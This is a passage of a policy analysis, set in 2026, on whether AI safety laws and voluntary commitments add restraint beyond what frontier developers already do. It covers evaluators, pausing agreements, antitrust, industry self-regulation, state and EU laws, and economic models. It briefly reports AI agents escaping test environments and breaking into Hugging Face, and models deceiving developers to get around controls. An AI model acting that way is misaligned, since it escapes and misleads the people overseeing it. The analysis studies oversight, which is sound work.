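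Rivals also can't easily check these steps. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Some of this is too suspicious, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so outsiders have some reason to believe that the delay happened, but securities law does not oblige Anthropic to wait any longer.

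### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could supply the missing evidence. In October, six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to what the company's own risk-assessment teams have. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can redact details in narrow categories, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

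Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, carry out limited investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval.

METR's staff could presumably see when a training run starts and whether anyone breaks the 14-day rule. If they report what they see, a rival learns something it could not learn from a press release. In the earlier model of two equal developers, each will pause if it thinks there is about an even chance that the other will, at least when both fear a catastrophe strongly enough. An honest witness inside each company might give its rival that much confidence.

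The weak point is that the company chooses its own evaluator. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic itself maintains that evaluators need economic and operational independence, expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. A law that guaranteed access would settle that negotiation in the evaluators' favour, including at companies that would never have invited them.

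### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised four layers of controls, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full. Several of them were already doing much of what they promised.

| Commitment | What signatories did before | What it might add |
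|---|---|---|
| Monitor models in training and use for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking | Developers tested their own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had widened their monitoring after the summer's incidents | Little at those two |
| Have an internal team check that the controls work | Anthropic had risk-assessment teams and OpenAI a safety systems department | Hard to tell from outside |
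| Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators | Most at companies that had promised nothing similar |
| Have an independent board committee oversee the work | OpenAI had a safety committee of its board | A committee at companies without one |

Anthropic began doing what the third commitment requires well before the accord, though that commitment looks the most demanding. In 2025, METR used unpublished documents and interviews with key employees to review a pilot risk report, and its review of part of the February 2026 report also drew on internal evidence.

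The accord leaves most of the details to the companies. The National Law Review noted that it sets no standard for who counts as independent, does not require anyone to publish an audit and does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. No agency supervises the accord, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* added that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of its four layers mentions protecting model weights, the area where companies had the worst record after 2023. None requires anyone to delay a model, so a signatory could carry out every commitment and still release models as fast as before.

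It could still add something if an auditor found a danger that the company missed, or if a director who had read the auditor's report insisted on a delay. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, and accepted that turning the four steps into law might make sense later.

### An agreement to pause

When developers distrust one another, a promise to pause only if others do suits them better than a promise to pause alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that decisions about the pace of innovation "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest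 group" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal by Alaga and Schuett, describes how a joint pause might work. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers receive a warning and also stop work on similar models. Everyone then investigates the ability and adds safeguards. The pause has no fixed length, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

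They described four ways to organise this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assessed how each would fare under American antitrust law, which protects competition.

| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
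| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to have models tested, share failures and pause | High |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells each of them when to pause | Lower, but still real |
| Legal requirement | Whatever the law demands | None |

The versions that would give rivals the most assurance without a law are therefore the ones most likely to be illegal.

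### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is on its face an agreement between competitors not to develop or sell certain products for a while.

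Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observed that the firm commitments, inspections and exit penalties that make a pause credible also help prove in an antitrust case that the companies made a deal. A safety defence might fail. The Supreme Court rejected one from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. A company that won its case could still spend years in court facing claims for triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause.

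Companies can lawfully watch and copy one another, because courts do not treat parallel conduct alone as an agreement. Altman did roughly this when he matched Amodei's promise on evaluators. Copying could work for a short delay that everyone can see, but it is much less suited to a long one, where each company would want to know when the others will resume.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reported that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* described his request as narrow, while Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, wrote that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called the combination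 of regulation and an exemption "moat-digging," meaning that it would protect established companies from newcomers.

Some officials doubt that developers need a waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. The two federal antitrust agencies also set a useful precedent in 2014, when they issued a policy statement reassuring companies that wanted to share technical information about cyber threats. But that statement deals with warnings about attacks and doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on when to release a product. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* found that existing statutory protections for joint research only partly cover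 such agreements. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported that an inquiry opened in February 2026 had not yet produced new ones.

Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether a safety pause restricts output. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge points out that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces production, whatever its stated purpose. He suggests that developers agree on safety procedures and let any delay result from them. Such procedures, like a rule that names specific tests, would also help rivals notice small cuts in precautions.

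A European case shows the risk of exempting developers from antitrust law too freely. Carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A private agreement between rival AI developers could likewise end whatever competition there is over safety, and a waiver without supervision would protect harmful agreements as well as good ones.

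A law that required developers to stop at a specified level of danger would avoid most of this, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. It could therefore add restraint even among developers that all want to pause, by letting them pause together when they may not lawfully agree to do so themselves.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves, and the results have varied widely. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years the programme had no independent inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

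*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program with other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

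In two later studies, published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for differences between companies that joined the programme and those that did not. They found that participation raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by more than half. One would expect this result if the programme worked mainly where it served the companies' own interests, because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant while neighbours breathe most of the pollution.

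The American nuclear industry did better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many from other operators, to inspect each plant and gives the plant a confidential grade. Chief executives learned one another's grades at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considered the grades when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants.

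Fear of a shared disaster did not always make plant owners act on INPO's criticism. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner had done little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and senior executives left. In Rees's account, INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator. A poor grade from INPO mattered much more when an operator knew that the regulator could close its plant. Emergency shutdowns of American reactors fell steeply in the years after 1979, but the regulator tightened its own requirements in the same period, so nobody can credit INPO with the whole improvement.

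Like the reactor operators, frontier developers could all face a ban after a catastrophe at one company, and Amodei urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face breach had been its own. But electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served separate regions, so an operator lost no customers by helping another. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and what an inspector learns about one company's safeguards may reveal how it trains its models. INPO also benefited because no new company could start a reactor without a federal licence. A new AI developer needs no such licence, so it could decline to join a similar industry body.

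### A private body with public powers

An AI body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' organisation, could draw on the people who know most about frontier models and change its tests faster than Congress can change a statute. Compulsory membership would cover developers that refuse to sign a pledge. If the government had to approve the rules, developers would find it harder to hide an agreement like the carmakers', and Congress could shield decisions made under that supervision from antitrust claims. Google's proposal for an industry-funded body is similar.

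Such a body would still need a law, and the companies that help write its standards might write them to suit themselves. Its main practical difficulty would be getting members to comply. INPO had this problem at Peach Bottom, where a member ignored its criticism until a regulator closed the plant. The accord's signatories already plan to meet and write standards. To give those standards force, Congress would have to make membership mandatory for every frontier developer and authorize a public agency to stop a training run or a release when a member ignores them.

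## Do the laws in force require more than developers already did?

The main AI laws in force in the European Union and the American states mostly require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. None of them lets a regulator stop a training run. The leading companies did much of what the laws require before any law required it, so the laws add most for companies that did less. The laws could also make the leading companies keep up their current practices when that becomes harder, but only where they require the practices themselves and not just the publication of them.

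### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the most. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that sell general-purpose models (those that can serve many tasks) in Europe, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties took effect. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a level GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

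The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers don't have to sign the code, but following it is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though it still has to obey the Act.

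Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. With some exceptions, it must also bring in independent evaluators. It promises to go on developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This promise is the closest European law comes to a duty to stop training, but the developer chooses the criteria and is the first to judge whether a model meets them. Companies had promised something similar at the Seoul summit in 2024. Under the code, they must also explain their reasoning to an official who can question it.

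### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

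SB 53 requires more than some companies had done before. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and xAI released Grok 4 that July but published its report in August. SB 53 would not have allowed either delay. The required summaries on internal use are also new, and they cover a stage that outsiders seldom see. However, the state cannot order a developer to change anything after reading them.

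The duty to report accidents has a gap. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. It is arguable whether the July breach met that description.

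*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects as whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Employees are among the few people who can see whether a company follows its framework, so protecting fewer of them made the law's other duties harder to enforce.

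New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California usually allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower; Tam described it as focused on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks.

| Law | Main duties | Who is covered | What leading developers did before | Maximum penalty | Documented change |
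|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, protect the model | Companies selling models in the EU above 10²⁵ operations | Tested for dangerous abilities and published frameworks, but disclosed little about protecting model weights | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Code signatories agreed to report to the AI Office |
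| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and keep to it, report on models and incidents | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Most had frameworks, but some model reports came late | $1 million per violation | Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Much the same, since SB 53 already applied to them | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
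| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of compliance | Frontier developers, from 2028 | METR had reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports | None for missing an audit before 2028 | Audits not yet due |

The changes in the last column are mostly new paperwork. None of the long pauses of 2026 came with a statement that one of these laws had required it.

### Publishing a plan and keeping to it

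A duty to publish adds restraint only if someone acts on what the company publishes, or if the company would be ashamed to publish the truth. A duty to follow a published framework is stronger because a prosecutor can compare what the company did with what it wrote. But how much this duty restrains the company depends on what the framework says, and Stelling and colleagues found that almost none of the frameworks at the time specified the level of capability at which the company would stop development.

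The first public dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that its framework had been ambiguous. The Midas Project could not take the question to court, because only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53.

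An independent audit would help with disputes of this kind, because an auditor with access to internal records could establish what safeguards the company had used and whether it had interpreted its framework the same way before the release. But a compliance auditor does not judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with a weak framework can pass every year.

### Can any law in force stop a training run?

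Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also block a release by restricting a model's sale in the EU, or require the developer to withdraw the model. Losing European customers would hurt any of the large developers.

The Commission has much less control over what happens before a release. If a developer means to sell a model in Europe, its duty to assess risks starts during training. But the Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, and it largely excludes models that a company keeps for its own use. An American developer could therefore obey an order to withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it to build the next one. Developers that exceed the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations take on more duties, but the thresholds don't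 limit how large a model they may train.

American state laws do not let regulators block a release. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban. The federal government forced Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks in June 2026, but it used export controls, and its order dealt with who could use the model.

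A court might be able to go further under older law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It objects to how OpenAI developed and tested its models, and calls the test environment "flawed and exploitable". California judges can order a company to stop an unfair practice, so the state could in principle win an order governing how OpenAI runs internal tests. Such an order would take a long time to win and would bind only OpenAI.

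### How consumer law can enforce a promise

The lawsuit followed a formal investigation and a September subpoena, announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that Bonta, the attorney general, also said his office was looking closely at Anthropic. OpenAI told CBS News that it had already strengthened its safeguards since the breach (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Little of that improvement can therefore be credited to the suit, though the prospect of a suit may have encouraged it.

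The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and by September it was investigating several developers. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a developer advertises that it never releases a model before outsiders have tested it, then releases one without outside testing, the false claim could be illegal even though no law required the tests.

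The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it seeks an order that governs the company's future conduct, and the company faces large fines if it breaks the order. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A company's voluntary promise can thus become a binding duty that lasts for years.

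SB 53 makes it easier to hold frontier developers to what they say, because it forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. It also forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. But laws against deception do not stop a company from promising less. A developer that announces it no longer requires outside tests can release a model without them the next day and deceive no one.

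### When copying current practice still helps

A law that only copies what careful companies do today can still add restraint later. In the calculation for a single developer, a one-month rule added nothing at first, but it added almost a month once a close rival appeared. A legislature may find it easier to pass the rule before the rival appears, when it requires nothing extra of the company.

Such a rule also covers companies that never adopted the practice. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarised Amodei's argument that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. Companies differ widely, as their records on the 2023 White House commitments showed. A law that required every developer to do what the best one did would therefore change little for the leading developers but a great deal for those doing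 less.

SB 53 gives only partial protection against backsliding, because it prevents a developer from quietly breaking its promises but lets it withdraw them if it does so publicly. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, with SB 53 in force, it revised the voluntary policy and dropped its pledge to pause. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

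The EU AI Act protects better against backsliding, because a developer that rewrites its framework still has a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can reject a framework that has become too weak. How strict the Act is in practice depends on the Commission, which had held its powers for only four months by December 2026.

The penalties also matter more as competition tightens. In the earlier example of two equal developers competing for a $100 billion prize, keeping both from racing took an expected penalty of $7.2 billion. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, about a fifth of the $7.2 billion in the example. A developer that expected to win the race could afford either fine, so the Commission's power to close the European market is probably the stronger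 threat.

### What Congress could add

Several bills in Congress would give the federal government powers that no state has. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring quoted it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has been revising it. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement and would override only state laws that are less strict.

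An emergency power of this kind adds restraint when a developer knows of a grave danger and continues anyway. OpenAI did not know of such a danger in early July 2026, but the audits and assessments in the same bill might have helped if an auditor had asked how OpenAI was containing its tests.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, halting advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to oversee it. Under the draft described in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), developers would then need the agency's permission to continue and would have to open their data centres to it. Because the agency would decide what counts as "advanced", the bill could be a mild rule or a near-total ban.

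The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and employees could lose the right to work in the industry for 10 years. These penalties would partly solve the judgment-proof problem, because executives would fear prison whatever the company's assets.

Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would strengthen liability by letting people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack into computer systems. They would remove some doubt about whether victims have a claim, and would help most with losses that a developer can afford to pay.

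President Trump can veto any of these bills, as McQue (2026) pointed out in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. There is some Republican interest in a narrower law. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026, said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hoped the parties would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk".

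### Amodei's five principles

Earlier in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for the government to have the power to block the release of models that fail safety tests. In his November essay, he asked for that power to cover training and internal use as well. He wants a law that applies only to frontier companies and rests on five principles, which Mynavi News detailed.

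| Principle | Closest duty in force | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Developers assess risks when they begin to train a frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | EU duties for models on their way to market, California's summaries on internal use | An assessment for every frontier model, including those a company keeps for itself |
| The government or licensed outsiders test models | The Commission's power to test, the EU code's independent evaluators | Compulsory American tests and a power to block release, training or internal use |
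| Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company | None | Access at companies that would not invite them |
| A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors | None | A delay, which an agency could extend |
| An agency can block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safety and security | The risk limits that developers set for themselves under the EU code | Limits that the developer does not choose |

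Anthropic already assesses risks when it trains and uses models internally, and it has given METR access. The first and third principles would therefore mainly keep Anthropic from stopping these practices, but they would immediately restrain a company that does neither. The second and fifth would restrain even Anthropic, because they would let someone else overrule it.

The fifth is also the least complete. Amodei would rather tie training to safety than cap the computing power a developer may use, and he suggests that an agency such as CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, should set the thresholds. Diario TI noted that he gives no values. Depending on where they are set, the thresholds could add nothing now, because no company will reach them for years, or stop the industry, because today's models already exceed them.

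Some critics doubt that Anthropic lobbies for what Amodei writes. Diario TI cited Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who argued that the company lobbies for minimal oversight. It also recalled that an Anthropic draft bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. Amodei's essay, however, says that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei also wants developers to remain liable for careless harm even if they comply with the new rules, so that the law would not weaken their existing private reasons for caution.

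### A speed limit on self-improvement

The fourth principle, the waiting period, deals with recursive self-improvement, which no law in force addresses directly. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI itself was much of the reason. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research.

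If each model shortens the time to the next, people have less and less time to examine what they have built. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei, who wants a required wait to act as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. During the wait, the developer could still use the new model for safety work.

The wait would delay the next model by less than its full length, because the developer could carry on with its older model in the meantime. Suppose the new model lets a company do research *k* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the company does work that would have taken the new model *w*/*k* days. So

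delay to the next model = *w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

| Speed-up from the new model | Anthropic's 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR's estimate is closest to the first row. If a company's research became twice as fast over a year in which it built four models, and the models caused all of the speedup, each model made research about 1.2 times as fast. With that speedup, the legal wait that Amodei proposes would delay the next model by about one or two weeks more than Anthropic's own wait would. That is a small delay for a rule that would also give researchers two or three months to study each new model before it helps build another.

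The delay grows as self-improvement gets faster, which is when people most need the time, so the wait suits the danger better than a fixed delay before release. But the formula assumes that the older model would need longer than the wait to build the next one. If the older model became able to build a successor within 60 days, the developer could let it do so, and a longer wait would not help. Only a power to block the next training run would help, which is a reason to combine the fourth principle with the fifth.

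A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none large enough to count as a much more capable model. The exception for safety work could be disputed, since the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Someone inside the company would have to see which work the new model was doing, and without the embedded evaluators of the third principle, the rule would probably restrain only companies that intended to follow it.

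### Why begin with principles?

Amodei's outline leaves most details to an agency, and there is a good case for this. He recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what the dangers would look like or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then might have required much useless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping legislators would learn from developers' disclosures what to regulate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* now says that transparency is no longer enough.

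*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with principles under close supervision, such as a duty to keep models secure, and moving over time towards specific rules, such as a duty to run a named test. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make companies' obligations clearer, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit a regulator that does not yet know which precautions work best. The paper also recommends urgently building up the regulator's expertise.

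The Hugging Face breach supports them. A legislature writing detailed rules in 2025 would probably have listed tests for developers to run on their models, and might well have overlooked the danger that agents would escape from the tests. A general duty to control the risks of internal use would have covered that danger, though OpenAI might still have failed to notice it.

A vague principle makes small cuts in precautions hard to prove, so it adds little unless the regulator has people who can examine a developer's work and the authority to reject it. Some requirements could be exact from the start, such as waiting 60 days or reporting an incident within 72 hours, because an agency can check compliance without knowing which safety test works best.

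## Can a binding rule reduce restraint?

The formula for added restraint never gives a negative result, because it assumes that a developer planning to wait longer than the law requires will still do so. Total restraint can fall if the law leads that developer to wait less than planned, or if it moves work to a company that takes fewer precautions. The AI laws in force are too new to have produced a clear example of this, so most of the evidence comes from economic models.

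### A weak duty on the wrong company

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a product that two companies build in turn. The first makes a general-purpose model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The second, a specialist, adapts it for a use such as health care or law. They move in this order:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the maker, the specialist or both, with strict penalties for falling short.
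2. The maker decides how much to spend on the model's performance and safety.
3. The specialist improves the model as much as it chooses and sells the product.
4. The two companies split the revenue in a fixed proportion.

Either company can walk away, and then neither earns anything. Customers pay more for a safer product, so some safety is profitable without any rule.

In the simplest version, each company gets half the revenue, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. If the maker supplies *g* units of safety and the specialist adds *d*, their profits from safety are

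maker: (*g* + *d*)/2 − *g*²

specialist: (*g* + *d*)/2 − *d*²

Performance follows the same pattern and earns each company a further 0.188. The table applies these formulas to several rules.

| Minimum safety level | Maker supplies | Specialist adds | Total safety | Maker's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
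| 0.45 for the specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.300 | −0.060 |
| 0.25 for the maker, 0.45 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 for the maker | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the maker, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.45 for the specialist lowers the finished product's safety from 0.50 to 0.45. The maker knows that the specialist has to make up any shortfall, so it stops spending on safety and still keeps its half of the revenue. The specialist then does only what the rule requires. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety in the same way. Below 0.375, the maker would earn less than its current 0.188 if it stopped spending on safety. Above 0.50, the specialist has to provide more safety than the two companies did together before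 the rule. At 0.60, the specialist loses money on safety but accepts this because it still profits from performance.

The fourth rule requires the maker to supply 0.25, which it was already doing. That requirement would change nothing on its own, but it stops the maker from leaving the work to the specialist. So a rule that only requires current practice can still prevent another rule from reducing restraint.

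The last rule leaves both companies better off than no rule would. Without a rule, each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so each does too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would profit by cutting back, and the maker knows this. The binding rule assures each company that the other will do its share.

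Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak duty on the specialist backfires whenever costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. They found the same result in simulations where the companies bargained over how to split the revenue. In their model, a duty on the maker alone never backfires.

The model's proofs cover one maker without competitors and one specialist. They also assume that the specialist can supply whatever safety the maker leaves out, which is doubtful for the gravest risks. A hospital could add checks on medical advice, but it could hardly remove an AI model's tendency to escape from a sandbox. If the law required the hospital to remove that tendency, the hospital would have to refuse the AI model, and the maker would lose the sale unless it fixed the fault itself.

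California, New York and the EU place their main frontier duties on developers, so this kind of backfiring is a poor argument against those laws. It is a better argument against regulating only the businesses that use AI. A developer might also test its models less if it expected a compulsory government review, such as the one in the American AI Security Act, to find their faults.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

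A binding rule may reduce restraint by leading a careful developer to do only what the rule requires. Customers may treat every compliant model as equally safe, so extra care no longer wins business. People inside the company who want an early release can point out that the law permits one. And if compliance protects the company from lawsuits, further care saves it less money.

In the single-developer calculation, a developer that bore all the harm from an accident waited 2.8 months, which left a 1.4% chance of an accident. Suppose the developer bears that harm entirely through lawsuits, and Congress requires a one-month wait and bars suits against companies that comply. The developer would then wait one month, 1.8 months less than without the law, and the chance of an accident would rise to 5%.

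A legal minimum can make the industry safer even if developers treat it as a maximum. Suppose one developer would have waited two months and its competitor none, and the law leads both to wait one month. Total delay is unchanged. The first developer's chance of an accident rises from 2.5% to 5%, but the second's falls from 10% to 5%, because the first month of safety work removes more danger than the second month. Expected damage falls unless an accident at the first developer would do more than twice as much harm as one at its competitor.

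The best protection against a rule reducing restraint is to leave liability in place, so that a company that meets the legal minimum can still lose in court if it was careless. American courts usually take this approach already. A different danger is that competitors will agree to do no more than the rule requires, as European carmakers did with the legal standard for exhaust fumes.

Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks can also lower standards, because a company that promises more is legally accountable for more. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, worried that a duty to publish and follow a framework could lead companies to write frameworks that commit them to little. Anthropic keeps its California compliance framework separate from its more ambitious voluntary policy, which is consistent with that worry. This doesn't prove that the law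 made Anthropic promise less, because competition also gave the company a reason to drop its pledge to pause. A regulator that can reject weak frameworks, as the European Commission can, reduces this danger.

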